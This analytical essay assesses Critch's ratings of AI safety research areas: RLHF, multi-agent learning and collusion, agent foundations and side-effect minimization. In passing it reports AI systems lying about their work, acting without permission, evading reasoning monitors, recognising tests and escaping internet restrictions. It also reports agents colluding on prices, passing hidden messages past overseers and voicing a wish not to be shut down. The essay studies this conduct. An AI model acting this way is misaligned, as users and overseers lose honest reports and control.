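Critch correctly forecast that companies would use preference learning in their products. People motivated by safety did much of the work that made this possible. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) described this work and defended his part in it. He joined OpenAI in 2017 and helped show that a system could learn from a practical amount of human feedback. His colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team, which completed its first project applying the method to language models in 2019. Christiano later took over the team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for products, and a group led by Ryan Lowe then put it to commercial use. By 2023 companies were using the method, known as RLHF, to train leading systems such as GPT-4 and Claude.

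Christiano saw RLHF as a first step towards methods for supervising systems whose work people can't easily judge. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person decide which is right. He thought researchers couldn't make much progress on these harder methods without a working version of RLHF, partly because the harder methods use the same technical components. Building RLHF would also show whether the failures people predicted for it actually occurred.

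He then responded to the claim that RLHF makes AI more profitable and so speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems, an argument close to Critch's. He thought the effect on profits was still small. Companies could get nearly the same results from *imitation learning*, in which a system copies good examples, and somebody would have developed RLHF anyway. He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by leaving it worse at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing reforms that would make taxes easier to pay, in the hope that annoyed taxpayers would resist any new tax.

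Christiano also argued that delay is partly temporary, because if AI products stay unimpressive, people underestimate the technology for longer and then increase spending abruptly when they realise their mistake. He expected researchers to do most of the effective safety work once they had systems closer to the dangerous ones. A year of delay early on might therefore give society much less than an extra year to prepare.

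The timing of the post made his claim about profits hard to accept. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two months earlier, and UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of additional investment in AI capabilities, and he attributed most of this to RLHF.

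Christiano replied that the underlying system had also improved a great deal since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because of its convenient interface and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. Habryka explained that he was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, of which $10 billion is 2% to 5%. Christiano was then willing to accept the figure.

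Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much sooner ChatGPT would bring advanced AI. Christiano guessed that it would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the extra money would go more directly into building very capable systems. RLHF is responsible for only part of either figure. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to it, or at least 4 to 8 weeks. In a footnote added much later, Christiano "wildly" guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

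Nobody measured any of these quantities, and Christiano was judging his own work. But the critic's estimate for all of ChatGPT was about four months at most, and international treaties often take years to negotiate. By either estimate, RLHF used up only a small part of the time Critch wanted to protect. This weakens the argument that preference learning does harm by speeding deployment, but it doesn't show that the research did much good.

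Habryka was more worried that ChatGPT would draw Microsoft and Google into a race, because more competitors would make AI harder to regulate. Another commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller rivals, and that sudden advances can frighten the public into supporting regulation. Christiano thought an earlier public awakening might be good, since people were doing little each week in 2018 to reduce the risk. Critch's argument assumes that society prepares during the time before deployment. If deployment is what makes society start preparing, deploying earlier loses less preparation than the lost time suggests.

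### Would other methods have worked as well?

The dispute about profits depended partly on whether companies could have built equally good products without RLHF. OpenAI had trained one version of its language model with imitation learning and a later version with RLHF, and Christiano thought the difference between them was modest. Habryka pointed to Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which behaved erratically and aggressively in public. The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF. Habryka argued that if Branwen was right, RLHF determined whether such a product could succeed commercially.

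The comparison is weak evidence because it relies on a guess about how Sydney was trained, and Microsoft may have done the training badly. One commenter pointed out that Sydney often repeated itself, while other chatbots trained without RLHF did not.

A later commenter guessed that RLHF improves ordinary answers only modestly but does much more to prevent bad ones. They also thought companies decide whether to release a product largely by how well they can stop it from doing what they don't want. If both guesses are right, preference learning helps most with the problem that holds up release. That would support Critch's threshold model and mean that Christiano underestimated RLHF's commercial importance.

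Evidence from this period about RLHF's direct effect on safety was also mixed. Some commenters thought RLHF made systems more likely to act like agents with goals of their own, citing a study by the AI company Anthropic in which chatbots trained with RLHF expressed a desire not to be shut down. Another reader answered that the researchers had found much the same behaviour in large language models without RLHF. Christiano agreed with a narrower worry, that systems trained this way will try to produce whatever people rate highly, even if that means harming the raters.

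### Systems that OpenAI withheld and released in 2026

Several of OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are a better test of the two release models. Under the threshold model, a company should hold back a system that isn't reliable enough, even if it has improved in other ways. Under the trade-off model, the company may release it anyway if the other improvements are large enough.

In late September OpenAI abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the system was meant for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, it was better than OpenAI's earlier systems at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was worse than its predecessor in two respects: it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't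 done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This fits the threshold model well, because OpenAI had a more capable product nearly ready and didn't let the added capability make up for the shortfall. The trade-off model can also explain the decision, but only if OpenAI weighted reliability heavily or the decline was large.

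Jain also said that "there's a trade off" in training, where developers want a system to stay within its instructions without giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on such "laziness" but become worse at staying within its authority. Christiano, however, was describing a company deciding whether to sell a finished system, so Jain's remark doesn't show that OpenAI would accept a less reliable product in exchange for a more useful one.

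The releases before and after this decision show that OpenAI didn't require improvement on every measure. In September it had released GPT-6 Astra even though its own tests found that the system's written reasoning had become substantially harder for people to monitor, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it held back the previous version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

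In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted OpenAI's test results for the new system. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports. In some tests it was also better at evading people who monitored its reasoning. OpenAI found that the system was worse than before at resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards, and adjusted how it refused high-risk requests. OpenAI then released the system while it was still worse than its predecessor on some measures.

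These decisions suggest a mixture of the two models, with OpenAI insisting on a minimum for some qualities and accepting losses in others. "Reliability" is too broad a term to describe this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for false statements, obedience to restrictions, deception of users, attempts to bypass safeguards and ease of monitoring, and a company could treat one of these as essential and another as negotiable. Three decisions by one company can't show how the industry behaves, especially since they came soon after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

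In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after it released GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also said that it had strengthened its alignment requirements since the Hugging Face incident in July. It now demanded stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and it acknowledged that this slowed its releases. This supports the part of Critch's argument that links alignment to timing. If OpenAI had known how to correct GPT-6.1 Astra's faults quickly, customers would probably have had the system in October.

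The change gives less support to Critch's assumption that the threshold stays fixed. If only accidents and public pressure raise it, alignment research will still do little more than speed up release. But a company can demand better evidence only if researchers know how to produce it. To the extent that new testing and training methods made the stricter rules practical, the research raised the threshold, as Nisan had suggested it could.

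The 2026 incidents also show that both models miss some harms, because they assume that harm begins when a company releases a product. Mint noted that many of the known incidents involved internal systems that OpenAI never planned to sell. A release threshold would not prevent such incidents, but better alignment during training might. OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems in September after one of its agents got past internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. It resumed training only after cutting off the systems' internet access.

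Critch had forecast almost no shortfall in technical progress in preference learning or robustness by 2030. But late in 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relied heavily on isolating its systems. Robustness had also become harder to check, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. If a system can tell a test from real use, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

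## Multi-agent reinforcement learning and agent foundations, rated 2 and 3

Critch expected the worst risks from AI to come from many systems interacting. Yet he gave multi-agent reinforcement learning, which studies how systems learn to interact, a helpfulness score of only 2. He gave agent foundations, which includes much of the theory of such interactions, a 3. He thought both subjects were well worth learning, but he objected to what people would probably do with the results.

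### Training several agents together

In ordinary reinforcement learning, one system learns by trial and error. When several systems learn at once, the best behaviour for each depends on what the others are doing, and they keep changing too. Critch sorted research on this problem by three distinctions:

- Goals: the agents may share one goal, have separate goals that partly conflict, or have completely opposed goals, so that one agent's gain is another's loss.
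- Training: one central process may watch all the agents and control how they learn, or each agent may learn privately.
- Communication: the agents may have a channel for messages that have no other effect, or they may learn about each other only by watching actions that matter in themselves.

Critch was more interested in agents that train separately, have partly conflicting goals and can send messages than in agents that share a goal and learn under central control. This is because AI systems from different institutions will probably be of the first kind. For example, a buyer and a seller who use negotiating programs both want a deal, but they want different prices, and neither lets the other control its program's training. Two robots in one company's warehouse would normally be of the second kind.

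Critch thought most work in the field would help companies deploy fleets of fast-moving machines that might endanger society. He thought the most useful projects were those that get separately trained agents with conflicting goals to cooperate. They might prevent destructive conflicts between fleets, in which people would be collateral damage. But he thought even these projects were risky, because they could also help machines cooperate or collude in ways that exclude humans. People might gradually lose influence and perhaps be replaced entirely by machines that cooperate better and faster than they do. The automated companies in his production web, which end up trading mainly with each other, are an example.

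Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Critch's post, thought that a world with several powerful AI systems would need them to be good at coordinating. She added that if each system's alignment is flawed, it might be better if they coordinated badly. Systems that faithfully represent their users can cooperate on the users' behalf, but if they share a flaw, they can also cooperate toward goals their users don't want. The value of cooperation research therefore depends on alignment, although Critch thought alignment work did little for existential safety.

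Critch rated the area's educational value at 6 because it shows researchers directly that groups of agents are hard to control. He believed that most existential risk from AI over the coming decades and centuries comes from the complexity of what such groups can do, and from people underestimating that complexity.

An experiment by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, gives an idea of what he meant. They trained one language model on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Pairs of models without this training failed in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pairs failed in 31 of 40 because they didn't clear a path. The two models had no conflict of interest. Each did what it was trained to do, so testing either one alone would not have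 revealed the problem.

### Is cooperation research a kind of social choice?

Sammy Martin, who was studying how learning agents behave in repeated votes, questioned the boundary between two rows of Critch's table. He pointed out that Critch and Krueger had described purely exploratory work, in which researchers would put the leading AI systems of the day into social dilemmas, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and classify the behaviour that emerged.

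The more ambitious goal in the November post was to make agents cooperate. Martin argued that this means choosing rules, such as a voting method, that lead agents to behave as people want. He considered this work to also be computational social choice, an area Critch had rated 7. Martin suggested that, by Critch's own standard, it should have a higher priority than a score of 2 implies. He could find only a handful of papers on it and expected many easy discoveries.

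Martin also described how the research might lead to regulation. Experiments might show that future AI systems are especially likely to coordinate in some damaging way, and that a particular rule would prevent it. Paul Christiano replied that he, too, found it notable that Critch saw such a large gap between social choice and multi-agent reinforcement learning. Before thinking deeply about it, he would have ranked the areas in a different order.

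Critch didn't reply to Martin, but his scores can be defended as ratings of typical work. If most papers in a field help companies run fleets and only a few propose rules for cooperation, the field might deserve a 2 and those few papers a 7. A student choosing a project would then learn more from Martin's classification than from the table. But Critch's worry still applies to work classified as social choice, since rules that make agents cooperate may work just as well when the cooperation harms people outside the group.

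### How cooperation researchers judge the risk of collusion

Less than a month after Critch's post, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, proposed a field devoted to helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They acknowledged that better cooperation can harm those left out of it and can undermine useful competition, as when companies fix prices or students share answers in an exam. But they hypothesized that large, widely distributed improvements in the ability to cooperate tend to make people better off overall.

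They argued that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect, which they thought would often be smaller. They also argued from history that larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have been more effective than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones.

Both arguments depend on the improvement being widely shared. If machines and their owners become much better at cooperating and most people do not, then most of humanity is outside the group and could suffer large losses. The historical argument could even support Critch's fear, because a large structure can outcompete a small one without benefiting its members. Dafoe and colleagues recognised that their case depends on the social context and called this an important open question. They and Critch therefore disagreed mainly about who would gain the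 ability to cooperate.

Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, made collusion more prominent by treating it as one of three main ways groups of AI agents can fail, along with conflict and failure to coordinate on a shared goal. They defined AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems and noted that it can arise without any developer intending it. They expected agents with a shared goal to coordinate better as AI improves, but warned that collusion may get worse.

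Hammond and colleagues were particularly concerned about safety methods that rely on AI systems not cooperating. In debate, for instance, the human judge may learn nothing reliable if the two systems secretly work together. They cite an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which one language model tried to send another a hidden message past an equally capable overseer. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the much older GPT-2 showed no ability to do it.

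Hammond and colleagues took seriously the danger Critch had described, but they still wanted more research on cooperation, along with new work on detecting and preventing collusion.

### Experiments with language-model agents

Most recent experiments use agents built on language models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. When the models played a dilemma only once, all of them defected.

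The researchers then changed the rules in four ways:

- Repetition: the same players meet again and again and remember what happened.
- Reputation: players meet new partners each round and can see the partners' records.
- Mediation: players may let a mediator choose for them, and its published plan depends on who else has done so.
- Contracts: players may agree to pay each other depending on what they do.

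Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation, and cooperation based on repetition fell sharply when partners varied. As an example of how contracts work, suppose the players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 2 points. A player then gets 1 point instead of 3 for defecting against a cooperator, and 2 instead of 0 for cooperating with a defector, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

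These results support Martin because they suggest that the choice of rules matters a great deal. Most of the models' explanations appealed at least partly to self-interest, so the rules didn't rely on kindness. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated populations in which the more successful models became more common, which made cooperation more frequent under the new rules. If institutions can impose suitable rules, competitive pressure therefore need not destroy cooperation, as Critch feared it might.

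Greater intelligence doesn't seem to substitute for such rules. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes agents that could help one another without losing anything themselves. Some disregarded the group's results even when instructed to cooperate, and more capable models sometimes cooperated less. Records of their private reasoning suggest these failures were often deliberate. Very small rewards for helping changed the behaviour of models that understood the task, while explicit procedures helped those that had trouble carrying it out.

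The points in these dilemmas measure only what happens to the players. If the players are two petrol stations, and cooperating means keeping prices high, the contract above would enforce a cartel at drivers' expense. Something like this may already have happened without a contract in Germany, where many petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017 onwards. Hammond and colleagues report a study by Assad and colleagues, which found that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competing stations and by 9% across all markets with any competition.

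Language models can also set high prices without being told to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment that compared two sets of instructions. Under both, the agents charged more than the Bertrand–Nash price, at which no seller could gain by changing its price alone. Prices were much higher when the instructions stressed long-run profit than when they pointed out that undercutting can increase sales. The agents with the long-run instructions already knew that undercutting could do this, so the wording seems to have changed their approach to the market rather than their knowledge of it.

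Such collusion can be fragile. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two agents told to value future profits settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level. Three such agents took longer but reached 36%, while four reached 11% and five reached 3%. Collusion also broke down when language models faced agents that used Q-learning, a simpler form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. These pairs didn't sustain high prices within 1,000 rounds, apparently because the Q-learning agents couldn't interpret the language models' signals. High prices survived some mixing of agents in the earlier experiment, so the effect of mixing probably depends on which agents are involved.

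*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studied markets where buyers and sellers both make offers. Sellers colluded more when they could message one another, and GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Regulatory oversight could reduce collusion, but sellers under urgent pressure sometimes kept coordinating prices despite it. The experiment covered only these two models and fairly short auctions.

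*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether agents will knowingly take an unfair advantage. The researchers offered agents a tool described as secret and unfair to the other participants. They recorded whether an agent accepted the tool separately from how it later used it, and included fair tools for comparison. They worded the offer in six ways and found that the wording affected whether agents refused. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's agents had coordinated without authorization outside collusion experiments, during the Hugging Face incident.

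The market experiments support Critch's view that cooperation and collusion are hard to separate, because patience and communication make both easier. The finding that collusion weakens as sellers are added is only partly reassuring. A cartel is unstable because each member can gain by undercutting the rest, whereas companies in the production web gain by trading with each other, so adding more of them wouldn't give any of them a reason to leave. Safety methods such as debate may also involve only two systems, which is enough for collusion.

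### The forecast of zero neglect

Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a neglect score of 4 in 2020 and forecast 0 for 2030. He expected the field to keep growing because agents that learn alongside each other provide useful training material. As one improves, the others face a harder problem. But he doubted that its researchers would become more concerned with society unless arguments like his persuaded them.

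Hammond and colleagues reviewed methods by which agents reward each other for cooperating or influence how others learn. By early 2025, these methods had worked only with fairly simple agents and environments, and researchers had not yet transferred them to language-model agents in any substantial way. Hammond and colleagues also called collusion between advanced agents "highly under-explored".

In April 2026 Tewolde and colleagues found that only two of the hundreds of tests on popular language-model leaderboards they examined concerned multi-agent systems. This count measures attention more than progress, but developers will struggle to show that their agents cooperate well if they rarely test it. The models' defection in one-off dilemmas is weaker evidence, since defecting is the best strategy there for a selfish player, according to game theory.

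A score of 0 by 2030 therefore looks unlikely if the technical need includes cooperation between rival institutions' agents and ways of detecting collusion. The forecast may prove more accurate if the need covers only what companies require to run their own fleets of agents. Critch's interest in separately trained agents suggests the broader reading, which would make 0 a surprisingly optimistic forecast from someone who expected the field to pay little attention to society.

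### Agent foundations and a million operations

Agent foundations draws on decision theory, which covers how a single agent should choose, and on game theory, which covers choices whose results depend on what others choose. It also includes bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited time and computing power.

How an agent should reason about near-copies of itself becomes a practical question when companies deploy many copies of the same AI system. Suppose two near-copies play the prisoner's dilemma from *CoopEval* once. The usual argument is that each should defect, because its choice can't affect the other's. Under evidential decision theory, as Hammond and colleagues explain, an agent instead treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do. If the agent thinks the other will make the same choice with probability *p*, it expects 2*p* points from cooperating and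 *p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p* from defecting, so it should cooperate if *p* is greater than 3/4. Agents that reason this way might avoid a damaging conflict, but two pricing agents might also keep prices high without communicating.

Critch thought researchers needed to understand agents very well because society will repeat certain basic operations so often. His examples include a person delegating a task to an AI system and one AI system building or upgrading another. He imagined an operation happening a million times, a modest number given the world's population, and calculated how safe each repetition must be for people to be just 55% sure that none causes a disaster such as extinction.

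If each operation is safe with probability *p*, given that all the earlier ones were, then a million are all safe with probability *p*^1,000,000. Setting this equal to 0.55 gives a *p* of about 0.9999994, so each operation can have at most about a 6 in 10 million chance of disaster. To be 99% sure that all million are safe, people would need to reduce that chance to about 1 in 100 million.

Critch's figure is an average on a logarithmic scale, so some operations can be riskier if others are safer. But a single operation with a 45% chance of disaster would use up all the allowed risk, even if the other 999,999 were perfectly safe.

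The calculation also seems to require less certainty when operations succeed or fail together. If a million copies of one system do exactly the same thing in the same conditions, they may all be safe or all be dangerous, and being 55% sure that they are all safe would be enough. Changing conditions make the copies less likely to succeed or fail together, which is why Critch thought robustness research could eventually help.

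Testing alone is unlikely to provide the necessary confidence. If an operation succeeds 1,000 times in a row, researchers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, a limit 5,000 times too high. Demonstrating the required rate would take about 5 million trials without a failure, and for disasters such as extinction even one failure would be unacceptable. People would need to understand why an operation is safe, which is a reason to want better theory. Whether agent foundations can supply that theory is a separate question.

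Critch made a similar calculation for harms that accumulate, such as pollution or resource use. He wrote that to keep the total harm from a million operations below 100 units, each operation must cause at most 0.00001 units on average. The correct limit is 0.0001 units, ten times higher. The mistake doesn't affect his point that harms too small to notice individually can add up to a serious one.

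### What a score of 3 can hide

Despite this argument for the importance of theory, Critch gave agent foundations a helpfulness score of 3 because a better understanding of decisions also helps people who want to manipulate them or build dangerous decision-makers. Advertisers could use precise models of human choice to control public opinion, which he thought had arguably already happened with crude models. Somebody might also use the theory to build an extremely capable decision-making system whose goals are incompatible with human existence.

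He didn't recommend secrecy, since fundamental theoretical results are hard to communicate even when researchers try. He advised researchers to apply their findings to interpretability, fairness, social choice and accountability, and was less sure about using them to make machine learning more capable in general.

*CoopEval* is an example of a targeted application. It uses established game theory to work out which rules should make cooperation rational, then tests them on real models. One of its supervisors was Vincent Conitzer, whose group Critch had named as a main source of valuable work in agent foundations. The cartel example shows that even a targeted application like this could be used for harm.

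Critch rated agent foundations highest for educational value because he thought it was the best area for exposing faulty assumptions about existential safety. He also considered it extremely neglected. He estimated that about half of the world's progress came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit with a small staff working on the subject, and he expected the field to grow little in universities.

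Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, complained in a later review of Critch's post that the table doesn't separate fields that do little from fields that both help and harm, like agent foundations.

The distinction matters to anyone choosing a project. Suppose every result in one field is worth 3 points to existential safety, while results in a second field are equally likely to be worth 9 points or to do 3 points of harm, so both fields average 3. A researcher who can tell good projects from bad ones can raise her average to 9 in the second field, but gains nothing from this skill in the first. A researcher who can't tell them apart averages 3 in either field, but risks doing harm in the second.

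Critch's explanation puts agent foundations in the mixed category, because he thought arbitrary contributions might not help but targeted ones could be "extremely helpful". Multi-agent reinforcement learning, which scored 2, may be similarly mixed, with research on cooperation among both its best and its most dangerous parts. A second score for carefully chosen projects would have shown readers how much they could gain by being selective.

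## Side-effect minimization and human-robot interaction, rated 4 and 6

Developers usually tell a system what to achieve and say little about what it should leave alone. A robot rewarded for crossing a room quickly has no reason to avoid knocking over a vase unless its designers included a penalty for doing so. Research on side-effect minimization aims to develop general methods that prevent such damage without a list of everything to avoid.

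### Attainable utility preservation

Critch listed four papers as good examples of the field, including *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019). The paper starts from the observation that damage tends to interfere with many goals at once. Paint on a factory floor interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with every product it could have made. A system that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore probably preserve its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have given it. The designers can then notice their mistake and correct it before the damage is permanent.

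The designers give the system a main reward function, R, and a set of auxiliary goals with reward functions of their own. For each auxiliary goal *i*, the system learns Q_i(s, a), which is the total reward it could expect for that goal if it took action *a* in situation *s* and then did its best. Rewards further in the future count for slightly less. The system compares this value with Q_i(s, ∅), where ∅ means doing nothing for one step:

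- Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|, the total change in its ability to achieve the auxiliary goals
- Scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅), its total ability to achieve them if it does nothing now
- New reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The designers choose λ, which sets how cautious the system is. Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, worth 10 and 6 points if it does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner would change these values to 4 and 7. The penalty is the sum of the changes, 6 + 1 = 7, and the scale is the sum of the original values, 10 + 6 = 16. With λ at 0.67, the default in the original tests, the robot loses 0.67 × 7/16, or about 0.29 points, so pushing the crate to take a shortcut worth 0.2 points would lower its overall score.

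The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses so that it applies when a robot disables its off-switch. Disabling the switch improves its prospects for nearly every goal, because the robot can't achieve anything once people shut it down.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. They compared it with an ordinary learning system and with relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises a system for reducing the range of situations it can reach.

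| Test | Side effect to avoid | Ordinary learner | Relative reachability | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passes | Fails | Passes |
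| Interference | Stopping a pallet before it reaches a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The researchers picked the auxiliary goals at random, so the goals contained no information about crates or people. They had expected to need an enormous number of them if the goals were unrelated, but five were enough. They attributed their method's advantage over relative reachability to design choices, such as counting gains, and expected the older method to pass all five tests with the same choices.

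The full method planned ahead using a perfect model of its tiny world. A version without a model failed the off-switch test. With λ above 1, the system was too cautious to be useful. It never reached the goal, because finishing the task ended its chances of achieving anything else.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, described harder problems. Doing nothing isn't a safe baseline for a system driving a car on a motorway. The size of a change also doesn't show whether it is good or bad, so somebody still has to specify what matters.

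Comparing each action with doing nothing can also remove the incentive to prevent harm. In one example, a robot leaves the house to go shopping, and wind from the open door will knock over a vase. If the robot looks ahead when it opens the door, it receives the penalty for the vase then, and closing the door behind it doesn't reduce that penalty. Lindner and colleagues concluded that researchers still needed a method that encourages a system to undo harm without encouraging it to undo its task.

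Work on the method has continued. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system runs, to guarantee a limit on how often bad outcomes occur in the long run.

### Accidents, outsiders and a shared river

Critch divided side effects into three kinds:

- Accidents harm the system's own user or owner, as when a delivery robot drops its customer's parcel.
- Unilateral externalities harm outsiders through the actions of one system, as when the robot drives over a neighbour's flowers.
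- Multilateral externalities harm outsiders through the interaction of a system with someone or something else, such as another AI system.

He thought harms to outsiders mattered more than accidents and were harder to detect, and that multilateral ones were the hardest to avoid. He scored the area only 4 because researchers had worked mostly on accidents. He agreed that it made sense to study accidents first, since they were easiest.

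Multilateral externalities are difficult because a developer can't work out the right limit for an AI system by studying that system alone. The limit depends on how many other systems there are. Suppose that 100 AI systems run factories for different companies along a river that can absorb 50 units of waste a day. Each system has a daily limit of 2 units and emits only 1, but together they emit twice what the river can absorb. A safe limit would be 0.5 units each, or 0.25 if another 100 factories opened.

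Attainable utility preservation wouldn't necessarily help. Each system would compare emitting 1 unit with emitting nothing while the other 99 carry on, so the river would receive either 100 units or 99. If the fish die whenever the total exceeds 50, they die either way, and each system would calculate a penalty of zero. If the harm grew with every unit, each system would calculate a small penalty and might accept it to get its work done. The method also measures the system's own abilities, so a fisherman's losses count only if they affect what the system can do.

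Courts would also struggle to assign blame. If a fisherman sued one company, it could respond that the river would have been overloaded even without its waste. Critch argued that harms with one responsible party are easier to define and punish under most legal systems. He therefore expected companies to reduce unilateral externalities enough to sell their products legally, and multilateral externalities to become urgent soon afterwards.

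He thought this applied beyond human law. When agents with different goals interact, they make each other's surroundings more complicated. Each has to spend more effort predicting the others and has less left for considering bystanders.

Critch cited no legal research for his claim. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) supports part of it with the case of an AI agent that places a harmful order after a seller's web page misleads it. The page, the search that found it, the model that followed it, the agent's authority to buy and the infrequent reviews all contributed to the harm. Liability can work only if someone keeps a record that lets a court divide the blame.

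Records wouldn't settle the river case, since they would show 100 companies obeying their limits. A government could cap the total at 50 units and divide it among the factories, as some governments already do with air pollution. This makes Critch's claim more convincing for lawsuits than for regulation. But a cap requires an authority over everyone who uses the river, which may not exist if the factories are in rival countries.

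### Research on several agents since 2020

Shortly before Critch wrote his post, the survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) noted that existing research dealt with the side effects of a single agent. It listed settings with several agents as an open question, but part of that question was how one agent might repair damage done by another.

*Be Considerate* (2021) moved the field towards studying externalities. Its method makes an agent consider how its actions affect the welfare of other people and agents, and what they will be able to do later. However, only one agent learns and the rest follow fixed rules, so the method suits externalities caused by one agent better than cases such as a river where all the systems are adapting to one another.

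*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) is the closest match to what Critch wanted. It studies robots that do no harm alone but cause harm together. In one simulation, several warehouse robots carry large shelves through a narrow corridor at the same time and block it for human workers.

Their method has four steps:

1. Each robot plans the best way to do its own task.
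2. A central monitor calculates a penalty for the harm that the plans would cause together.
3. The monitor divides the penalty among the robots. Each gets a basic share, plus more if it could have reduced the harm by changing something under its control.
4. The robots plan again, putting their tasks first and reducing their penalties where they can.

The basic share matters in cases like the river, where no factory can prevent the overload alone. The formula would divide the blame equally, so each of the 100 systems would receive 1% of the penalty instead of none.

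Rustagi and Saisubramanian simulated groups of up to 100 robots, and their method reduced harm more than the alternatives they tried. In a test with two real robots, the rate of harmful encounters fell from 40.3% to 10.3%. The layout made some of these encounters unavoidable. A version of the *Be Considerate* method, adapted for several agents, had a rate of 46.8%, worse than making no attempt to avoid harm. They explained that the joint penalty was small with so few robots, so each robot was less careful.

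The method works for a warehouse because one owner can install a monitor, define what counts as harm and require every robot to accept the monitor's penalties. Companies that share a river have no such monitor, and some would gain by ignoring one. The research moved in the direction Critch wanted but covers only the easier case of agents that cooperate.

Other AI safety researchers have begun to describe the harder case. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) gives an example similar to the river, in which many agents make uncoordinated requests to the same online service until they exhaust it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) examined papers that connect AI safety with AI ethics. The rarest theme it found was that individually safe systems may not be safe collectively, which only six papers across the two fields discussed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*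 (2026) concluded that there was still little evidence of failures caused by interacting agents in systems already in use.

Accidental side effects also still happen. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and found that they made changes the user hadn't authorised in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs in which they achieved the user's goal. Ambiguous instructions made such changes more likely, but the rate was still 8.4% when the instructions were clear.

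These results complicate the order of events Critch expected. Companies already sell agents for office work, so multilateral externalities may become urgent while accidents are still common. His forecast that side-effect minimization would still be fairly neglected in 2030, with a score of 4, looks reasonable so far.

### Human-robot interaction and researchers' habits

Critch recommended human-robot interaction mainly for its effect on researchers. He thought the world would be better off if most people in AI moved into the field, "simply because" they would have to think more often about real people's desires, values and vulnerabilities. His examples of good work include self-driving cars that account for how human drivers will react to them. Engineers on such a project have to consider what might frighten or confuse a driver.

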